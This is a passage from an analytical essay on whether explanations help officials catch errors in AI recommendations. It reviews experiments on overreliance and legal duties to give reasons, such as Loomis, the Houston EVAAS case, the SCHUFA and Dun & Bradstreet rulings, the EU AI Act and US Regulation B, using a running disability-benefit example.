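Reasons help Marsh only if they look different when the recommendation is wrong. One way to make them do so is to make the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using five maze-solving experiments with a total of 731 people. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

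Mazes are unlike benefit claims, but work on language models has found something similar with ordinary text. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. Contradictions within an explanation also make people more cautious, but reviewers get no such warning when a model is wrong without contradicting itself.

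*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about records of events. In one version, each claim came with a citation that opened a window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind it. People rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the computer code behind the analysis. For correct claims, the study did not show that citations worked better than code. These results suggest that citations can help reviewers tell correct claims from incorrect ones, although participants only rated claims and did not make decisions that anyone would act on.

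Pointing to evidence doesn't always have this effect. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged factual claims with the help of a system's verdict. Some saw an explanation of the verdict based on extracts from the evidence, others saw an explanation of how certain the system was, and the rest saw neither. The explanations neither increased nor reduced people's reliance on wrong verdicts, whereas fluent summaries had misled people in earlier studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment in more detail, adds that participants found the explanations more helpful than having none. One participant said that reading them had sometimes exposed errors in the system's logic, but any such discoveries were too few to show up in the results.

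*Show me the evidence* also warns that a system could mislead people by picking convenient passages or quoting them out of context. A page that cited only the doctor who found Dale fit for seated work would do this.

Designers can make people more suspicious of a system, for instance by withholding its answer or making them commit to their own answer first, but this is not a good substitute for giving them something to check. *PaperTrail* and *Justified or Just Convincing?* both describe studies in which such measures reduced overreliance but did not reliably help people follow right answers and reject wrong ones. Some of these measures also slow people down, which is a problem for Marsh, who has forty files to clear.

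### A large gain on law school questions

The most encouraging recent result is in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone saw an AI system's answer. Some also saw the probabilities it assigned, an explanation by an expert, or an explanation by a language model:

| Support | Followed the system when it was right | Got the answer right when the system was wrong | Overall accuracy |
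|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here, people who saw the language model's explanations followed more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. This is probably in part because an LSAT question contains everything a person needs to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. That can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations of the same questions helped much less.

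Judging from the figures, the system was right on about 60% of the questions, so accepting every answer would have given the same score. Only the group shown the language model's explanations did better. They corrected 47.5% of the system's wrong answers and wrongly rejected 10.8% of its right ones, a ratio of about 4.4. When a system is right 60% of the time, any ratio above 1.5 beats accepting every answer.

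Marsh's model is right 95% of the time, so the ratio has to exceed 19. If he behaved exactly like the best LSAT group, he would decide about 87% of claims correctly, well below the model's accuracy on its own. This isn't a forecast, since he would probably behave differently with a more accurate model, but it shows that an explanation can work very well in an experiment with a mediocre system and still not be good enough for the systems that agencies most want to use.

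### Practice and feedback

Most experiments give people little chance to learn what a good explanation looks like. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) recorded how each experiment was set up in the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included groups that got this feedback.

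Feedback seems to matter a good deal when people have explanations. With explanations but no feedback, people and systems together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can use feedback to learn when the system is reliable. These results don't contradict Haag's small positive effect, because Haag compared people who had explanations with people who had only the recommendation, which is an easier standard to beat.

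The conclusion is plausible, because reviewers have to see some mistakes before they can learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany them, but there is little evidence for it. Only 24 of the results came from groups with both explanations and feedback, and the uncertainty range around their average includes zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded and found the same pattern, but call their own result "by no means definitive".

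If they are right, Marsh's job is badly designed for learning. He hears that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals and wins, which may take months. He is unlikely to hear that an approval was wrong, because claimants don't appeal against payments they weren't entitled to. The agency could have him practise on old files that senior assessors have studied in full, and show him the assessors' decision after each one.

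### Lay participants and professional reviewers

Marsh knows the benefit rules, has handled hundreds of claims and may have to defend his decisions to a tribunal. He could reasonably object that this makes him different from an anonymous person on the internet guessing whether a hotel review is fake.

Two older medical studies suggest that expertise doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, asking them to judge the causes. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with an explanation that marked areas of the chest X-ray. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The difference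 between these two drops was not statistically significant, so the explanations provided no reliable protection against a biased model.

Myura Nagendran and colleagues studied 86 intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making* (2023). An AI system's suggestions changed the doses the doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation did not increase this effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanation were unrelated to whether it had influenced them. An agency that asks its officials whether they like a new explanation screen will therefore learn little about whether the screen works.

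Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between experts and other participants in how well they combined with AI. They compared experiments with different tasks, so the result can't show that experts and lay people respond alike. Still, this result and Dell'Acqua's findings on recruiters put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that professionals are immune.

In some ways, experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Participants see a few dozen cases and know that someone is studying their decisions. The systems are often wrong, so people who stay alert soon find a mistake. Marsh reviews claims all year and sees a mistake in about one claim in twenty, or one in five if he sees only refusals. In other ways, experiments may underestimate him, because he can telephone Dale's doctor or ask a colleague, while participants have only what is on the screen.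 Participants also don't have to write reasons that someone will later question. Supporters of reason-giving most need to know whether that obligation makes officials catch more of a model's errors, and the experiments that Haag pooled were not designed to test this.

### Do the null results count against explanations?

The objection that researchers tested bad explanations has some merit. The studies that Haag pooled mostly used feature attributions and counterfactuals, which don't tell a reviewer whether the output is correct. That may explain why they didn't help much. Haag's interpretation is that an explanation has to suit the task, and that the same chart might help with one decision and get in the way of another. In one earlier study that Haag describes, explanations changed how people weighed information in an investment task, sometimes for the worse.

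However, this reply is worth taking seriously only if its supporters say in advance which explanations should work. Otherwise it could excuse every failure. Fok and Weld do make such a prediction, which is that explanations will help when they make an answer easier to check. The results for the maze experiments, the chatbot citations and the verifiable sources in Kim and colleagues' study support it. The fact-checking experiment doesn't, since people had extracts from the evidence and still followed wrong verdicts about as often.

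The null results are good evidence against buying a standard explanation tool to help officials catch more mistakes. They are much weaker evidence against requiring the agency to show where in Dale's file each statement comes from, because few of the experiments have tested this. They are not evidence about whether Dale should get reasons, since an explanation that doesn't make Marsh more accurate may still help Dale see which fact to dispute.

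### Trust and appeals

Explanations may also affect whether people appeal a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. According to the UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, others received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

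On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it reached the recommendation. Feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

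The researchers present this as good news for courts, and it partly is. People who lose a case have an interest in being treated with respect, and a hopeless appeal takes time and money. But the study doesn't show that the explanations helped people judge whether the decision against them was right. A general description of how a system works, which contains nothing about the person's own case, lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation did. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from receiving any explanation, rather than from being convinced by the reasons in one's own case.

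That might still be reasonable if the general description included evidence that the system was reliable. The press release doesn't quote the explanations, so we can't tell from it whether they informed people or only reassured them. The best test would be to compare appeals against correct and mistaken decisions, but the press release doesn't mention such a comparison. Informative explanations should discourage appeals mainly against correct decisions and encourage them when the reasons reveal a mistake, while explanations that only reassure would discourage appeals equally whether or not the decision was correct.

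The difference could be large for people in Dale's position. Suppose Marsh confirms all 2,000 recommended refusals, 400 of them wrong, and a tribunal corrects every mistake that reaches it. If half of the claimants appeal, 200 people get back a benefit they were entitled to. If a reassuring letter lowers the appeal rate to 40% for everyone, that number falls to 160. The agency would see fewer appeals and higher trust, but 40 more people would wrongly go without their benefit. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues raised this concern when they argued that software-generated explanations are best at making people accept decisions.

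Other research on courts has also focused on how a process seems to people. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, and that the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were interpretable. Perceived fairness matters for a court's legitimacy, but people can think a mistaken decision is fair.

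Nobody in the Dublin study had lost a real case, and a refusal is easier to accept when it is imaginary than when it leaves someone unable to pay the rent. Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them.

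## What explanation does the law require of those who decide with AI?

The experiments give little reason to expect a standard explanation to help Marsh catch the model's errors. The law often requires explanations anyway, because people like Dale need them to contest decisions and courts need them to review those decisions. "The right to an explanation" refers to several different duties.

A law can require an agency to explain an AI system's role in a decision, to explain the decision itself, or to justify it, and can impose any of these duties without the others. Suppose the agency writes to Dale that a model analysed her file and recommended refusal, and that an official confirmed the recommendation. This explains the system's role. If the agency adds that it refused her because a doctor found her fit for a full day of seated work, it also explains the decision. To justify the decision,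 it would have to show that this finding meets the statutory test and outweighs the specialist's report.

### Why courts need reasons

Public authorities generally have stricter duties than companies. In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* describes this duty as a pillar of administrative law, meant to let individuals challenge decisions and courts review them. National authorities have similar duties under their own laws, though the details vary.

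A court that reviews an official's decision usually asks whether the official applied the right rule, considered the relevant evidence and drew a conclusion the evidence could support, rather than deciding the case again. If Marsh's note says only that he confirmed the model's recommendation, the court can't answer any of these questions without doing the agency's job.

American courts require a federal agency to state a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. They also judge the decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot rescue it with a new justification during the lawsuit, even a good one. The US Supreme Court laid down this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943).

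The law mainly requires officials to justify their decisions, and it is unclear how much they must explain about a model when they relied on its recommendation. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI, but that it leaves several points unclear. It also concludes that neither data protection law nor the EU's AI Act, still a draft at the time, filled these gaps.

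### A secret risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included an assessment from COMPAS, the commercial formula that Rudin criticised, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

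In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the score because the developer treated the weights as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument. It noted that Loomis had seen the same report as the sentencing judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts showed the score was wrong.

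However, the court ruled that judges may not treat a COMPAS score as the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. It also required any report that contains a score to warn the judge that the developer keeps the weights secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

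Wisconsin requires judges to justify a sentence on grounds other than the score, and requires the report to disclose the score's weaknesses, but nobody has to explain the score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the sentencing judge had explained that independent factors supported it. The judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

That assurance is weak evidence, since people often misjudge what influenced them. The other factors also overlapped with the risk score, which depends largely on criminal history, according to the developer's guide. The judge had already considered that history, so a high score may count the same convictions twice. He could have noticed the overlap without knowing the weights, but he would have needed them to know how much new information the score added.

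The decision was unanimous, though two judges wrote separate opinions. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer of COMPAS had said he did not design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

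### Teachers who could not check their scores

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model that the software company SAS owned and kept secret. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the difference is. A teacher whose result was below −2 received the lowest rating.

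In a made-up example, a teacher's pupils fall 3 points short of average progress, with a standard error of 1.2, so her result is −2.5. If the system has mistakenly counted some of another teacher's pupils as hers, and the true shortfall is 2.1 points, her result should be −1.75 and her rating should be better. She could lose her job because of this mistake and have no way to discover it.

The Houston school district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the district's procedure was constitutional. Under earlier decisions, a public school teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to be able to show any error. The judge found ample evidence that the district had failed to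 meet this duty to explain its decisions.

SAS would not disclose its software to the teachers or even to the district, which did not check the scores or hire anyone else to check them. The district admitted that no teacher could reproduce her own score from the information available. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, even with much more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district also acknowledged that mistakes could occur, and it did not promptly correct a score even when someone found a mistake in it.

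The judge let this claim go to trial but dismissed the claim that using the scores was irrational. The Constitution requires only a loose connection between a public employer's methods and its aims, and a crude measure of teaching can meet that standard. The district therefore had to give teachers enough information to detect a miscalculation, but it had to prove much less about whether a correctly calculated score measured good teaching.

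The judge thought that if a public body bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret for due process, the remedy is to stop using it that way, not to make SAS publish its secrets. The two sides settled in October 2017, before any final judgment, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay 237,000 dollars in legal costs.

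The two American cases on secret algorithms differ in important ways, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. Loomis could check most of the facts behind his score, and the judge gave other grounds for the sentence. The Houston school district had dismissed teachers because of the score itself, and they could check neither the data nor the calculation. Dale's case is more like Loomis's if Marsh decides on the medical evidence, and closer to the Houston teachers' if he simply confirms the recommendation.

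### Algorithms that revise their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection law that allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French legislation is constitutional. They objected partly to algorithms that learn and can change their own rules.

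The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law, but with strict conditions. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base an individual decision on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which must then reconsider the case without relying only on the algorithm.

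The authority must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to her. The Conseil concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This clearly rules out a system that keeps learning from new claims and changes its criteria without anyone's approval. It is less clear whether it rules out Dale's model, which learned from old claims once and has not changed since. The agency could say that it approved the finished version, but it can't explain in detail how the model treated Dale's file, so it would probably fail the broader condition. The rule concerns decisions that rest entirely on an algorithm, so an agency could try to avoid it by adding a human signature.

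French administrative law gives some protection in that case too. If an algorithm contributed to a decision about her, a person can ask how and how much it contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, and what weights it applied to her situation. These details explain the system's role better than those required by almost any other rule described here. For a points system with ten inputs, an authority can supply them on one page. For a neural network, it can list the data but can hardly state the weights in a form Dale could use.

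### Reasons written by a machine

These cases concern systems that give too few reasons. A language model can write as many reasons as the law requires, and an official only has to sign them.

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's unemployment benefits agency to use a Google system in disputed claims. The system would be given the hearing transcripts and documents, recommend a ruling and write the analysis. A human referee would review the ruling and sign or revise it. The agency hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

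If the five minutes include the referee's review, the referee can't be reading much. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a one-hour hearing produces a transcript of about 9,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute takes 36 minutes. In five minutes, the referee could read the recommendation and perhaps look up one or two quotations.

An appeal may not correct an AI system's mistake. A Nevada court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions such as which witness to believe. If the system misreads the testimony and the referee signs the decision, the court may have to accept the mistake as a finding of fact. Pasquale reports that the staff of two American federal judges had already used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

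Even when a draft is accurate, it is unclear whether its reasons count if nobody did the reasoning. Pasquale relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. The law required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he had relied on a summary and so considered only someone else's view of them. The court held that he could have help finding out what the documents contained, but had to understand them and form his own view of their merits.

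Pasquale also argues that a language model is no substitute for a human clerk, because it merely predicts words and has no experience of what a refusal would mean to the person. This argument relies on disputed claims about language models, and the Australian rule doesn't depend on it. Under that rule, the person with the legal power must do the considering, and the minister in *Tickner* lost even though a human wrote the summary. The rule would allow Marsh to use a machine-written draft, provided that he reads both medical reports, reaches his own view and then checks that the draft expresses it.

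The absence of human reasoning therefore matters more for some purposes than others. A tribunal can still check whether a machine-written justification is sound. But if the law entitles Dale to have an official consider her case, even a flawless justification is not enough, because no official gave her case the consideration it describes.

A court can rarely tell from the decision alone whether the official read the file. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" of such decisions, but he has doubts, which Pasquale quotes, about their cost and about how anyone would verify the result. The agency's software could supply some evidence by recording which documents Marsh opened, how long he kept them open, and what he changed in the draft. These records would not prove that he thought about the claim, but they could show that he never opened the specialist's report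 and therefore did not weigh it.

Courts in Britain and Australia can set aside a decision if the official mechanically followed a rule or tool instead of exercising discretion. The United States has no equivalent doctrine, and similar American cases focus on the explanation rather than on whether anyone considered the arguments. A language model can therefore satisfy the American requirement more easily, at least formally.

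Pasquale accepts that not every decision needs a person's reasons. If a camera filmed a driver passing a red light, a computer can report what happened, and the driver can appeal to a person if the report is wrong, but disability claims are rarely that simple.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

A private company doesn't usually owe the public reasons for its choices. In the EU, its main duties to explain come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data by companies and most public bodies. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

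Credit agencies could get around these rules by saying that the lenders made the decisions. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for the data behind that information, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the banks made the decisions.

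The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that a score is itself a decision if the bank draws strongly on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not have given a useful explanation because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

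The ruling concerns lending, but it also affects employers and insurers that buy scores from someone else. If Marsh confirms almost every refusal, Dale could use the ruling to argue that the recommendation is the real decision. However, the CJEU case involved two separate companies, and an agency that uses a model internally might persuade a court that its case is different.

The GDPR mainly requires an explanation, but some of the rules around it require justification. The judgment sets out a German statute under which the data used for a credit score must be demonstrably relevant, according to a recognised statistical method, and must not consist only of the person's address. A company that scored OQ on her address alone would break that rule even if it satisfied a duty to explain by telling her exactly how her address had lowered her score.

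### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR (2025)* adds that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision, or even a proper reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this ruling then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet should do.

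According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

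The word "actually" matters because a leaflet stating that credit scores depend on age, address and payment history would describe a procedure without telling the customer how it was applied to her. A more useful explanation, to take an invented example, would be that the system gave most weight to the eleven months it had on record for her current address, and would have accepted her after three years there. She could then show that she had lived there for five years.

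The company's explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so it isn't enough to hand over an algorithm that the customer can't follow. *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, quotes a passage in which the court asks companies to find simple ways to give the rationale or the criteria, without requiring the full algorithm. This makes sense for the customer, but an expert helping her might learn more from the algorithm than from a summary.

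A company can't refuse access simply because the information is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that national law may not have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Wisconsin let the developer keep its secret and told judges to be careful, whereas this procedure at least lets an independent body examine the information.

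### Do these explanations help people contest decisions?

In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that the Austrian ruling may do more to pacify people than to help them. The company chooses and writes the explanation, and it has an interest in avoiding responsibility for mistakes. Since the court excludes information that is too technical for a layperson, outsiders may be unable to check whether the explanation is true. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not include a right to an accurate one.

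This goes too far if taken literally. The company must describe the procedure "actually applied", so a false explanation breaks the rule. But the customer has to find out that the explanation is false, and Metikoš is right that the ruling gives her little help with that. The company could give her a neat counterfactual from a tool that misrepresents the model, and she and the company's staff might both fail to notice.

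The trade-secret procedure could partly solve this problem, because the authority could inspect the system as well as the secret. Metikoš is sceptical about that too. Data protection authorities already have more work than they can handle, so a company could use the procedure mainly to cause delay, and a customer who wants a 10-euro phone contract will probably give up.

The Dublin experiment supports the worry about pacification, since people who received any explanation were less inclined to appeal. It shows that companies would benefit if their explanations were misleading, but not that European explanations are misleading. Metikoš would prefer models simple enough to explain reliably, at least where the stakes are high, and more access for outside critics. With that access, critics could verify a company's explanation, and simpler models would make it easier to do so.

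### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding who gets public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and selecting job applicants. Dale's model would almost certainly fall under Annex III.

Article 14 concerns people like Marsh. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.

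This comes close to requiring reasons. The Act mentions tools that help to interpret the output, but doesn't require the system to explain each recommendation. An agency could argue that Marsh understands the model's limitations if he knows its error rates, and that he interprets "refuse" correctly if he knows what the word means. That reading would leave him unable to tell which refusals to reverse. A court that takes the word "effectively" seriously could demand more, but it would have to decide how much.

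Article 86 gives people like Dale the right to ask for an explanation of a decision. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of one of the listed systems, affects the person significantly and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation that used the system must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions, including one for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

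Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a decision is not fully automated, so the agency can't avoid it by pointing to Marsh. The right covers both the system's role and the decision. Article 86 doesn't expressly require a justification, though Dale may be entitled to one under administrative law.

Metikoš hopes the CJEU will read Article 86 as requiring interpretable models. The court had not yet interpreted the article when he wrote in August 2025. The wording gives his reading limited support, because it refers to the main elements of the decision rather than of the computation. Marsh can state those elements if he weighed the medical reports himself, but not if he merely signed the decision. Article 86 may therefore give agencies more reason to have officials weigh the evidence themselves than to replace their models.

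Neither article will help Dale soon. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers Article 14. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the postponed classification of systems as high-risk, so people probably can't rely on it before then either.

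Borrowers get a more specific right sooner. Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies through national laws from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender has assessed their creditworthiness by automated means. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

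Article 18 also requires the lender's information to be relevant, necessary and proportionate, and bars the lender from using data from social networks. A lender that used someone's posts to judge that she was likely to default would break the rules even if it could fully explain that judgment.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

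Under the official commentary on Regulation B, this duty is narrow. The lender must give the reasons that actually led to the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan (the commentary's example is the age of her car). But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. The lender must therefore explain the decision faithfully but need not justify it. That would not satisfy the mortgage applicant in Taylor's example, who wanted to know why her short loan history mattered.

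Lenders have difficulty giving the true reasons for a decision when the model is opaque. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, stated in a circular that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. A lender that can't identify the specific reasons for its decisions can't lawfully use the model to make them. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against choosing the closest reason listed on a standard form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of the kinds of shops she used could not simply write "purchasing history".

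The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, and a court could reach the same conclusions as the circulars. But lenders and applicants can no longer rely on the statement that complexity is no excuse as the regulator's current policy.

Outside lending, American law generally requires less. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer or insurer that turns someone down because of a report from an outside consumer data agency must tell her which agency supplied it, so that she can obtain the report and dispute mistakes. An employer must normally also show her the report before it acts. These rules help if the agency has confused her with someone else, but they don't require the employer to explain how it used the report, and they may not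 help at all if the employer scored her with its own model.

Colorado tried to fill this gap with its AI Act of 2024. The legislature postponed the Act before it took effect and took up a new bill, SB 26-189, in 2026, so the 2024 text may not reflect current law. It is still a useful model because it combined duties that other laws impose separately. A company that used a high-risk AI system to refuse someone a job, loan or insurance policy would have had to give its principal reasons and explain how, and how much, the system contributed to the decision. The person could also have corrected wrong data and appealed the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

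## Who can answer for a decision when the system cannot explain it?

These laws put duties on agencies, lenders and employers, but an organisation can answer only through people. If a tribunal asks who is responsible for wrongly refusing Dale, Marsh can say he relied on a model that is nearly always right. His managers can say they employed him to check it, and the supplier can say it only sold a recommendation.

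### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. When a machine acts on what it has learned from data, its maker may be unable to foresee a particular output and its operator unable to prevent it. Blaming the machine makes no sense either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought society would have to live with it or give up such machines.

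Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists or that it matters much. Peter Königs objected in 2022 that people who worry about it haven't made clear when it arises or why it would be so bad. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp denied in 2023 that such gaps exist. On their view, nobody is to blame when people take a reasonable risk with due care and harm follows anyway. Otherwise, they argued, somebody such as a developer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame for a machine that was riskier than it should have been.

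This seems right about the benefit agency. If one in five of the model's recommended refusals is wrong, and the managers knew that or never checked, they are to blame even though none of them foresaw the mistake about Dale. But she may need an account of the refusal and a correction more than she needs someone to blame. In Bovens's sense, the agency can owe her both even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy, but somebody still has to be able to give the account.

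### Can a reviewer be responsible without reasons?

The philosophers Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argue that someone in Marsh's position often can't be responsible for a decision unless he has access to the reasons behind the recommendation. In their example, Herbert, a manager, rejects April, a Black job applicant, because a hiring system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to think it is sound.

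They think April should be able to blame somebody. The prospect of blame makes people like Herbert more careful. And unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April can reasonably want someone to admit to wronging her and make amends. The developers are poor candidates for blame because many people contributed to the system, perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output, and they may have built the least biased system possible. Herbert made the decision, so he is the obvious person to answer for it.

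But people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If someone turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through a freak fault, she is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. If he could see that the system gave weight to her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college was historically Black and suspect discrimination.

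Disagreements between Herbert and the system cause a further problem. Suppose he has good but inconclusive reasons to shortlist April, but the system ranks her lower. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues consider his choice arbitrary whether he follows the system or his own judgment. If he and the system agree, he didn't need its advice.

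Their solution is to tell Herbert which facts the system relied on, how much each counted, and whether any fact cancelled another. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system might count the bribe against April's character, or it might merely stop counting Yale in her favour. Herbert might accept one of these reasons and reject the other, but a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the job without the bribe doesn't show which one the system used.

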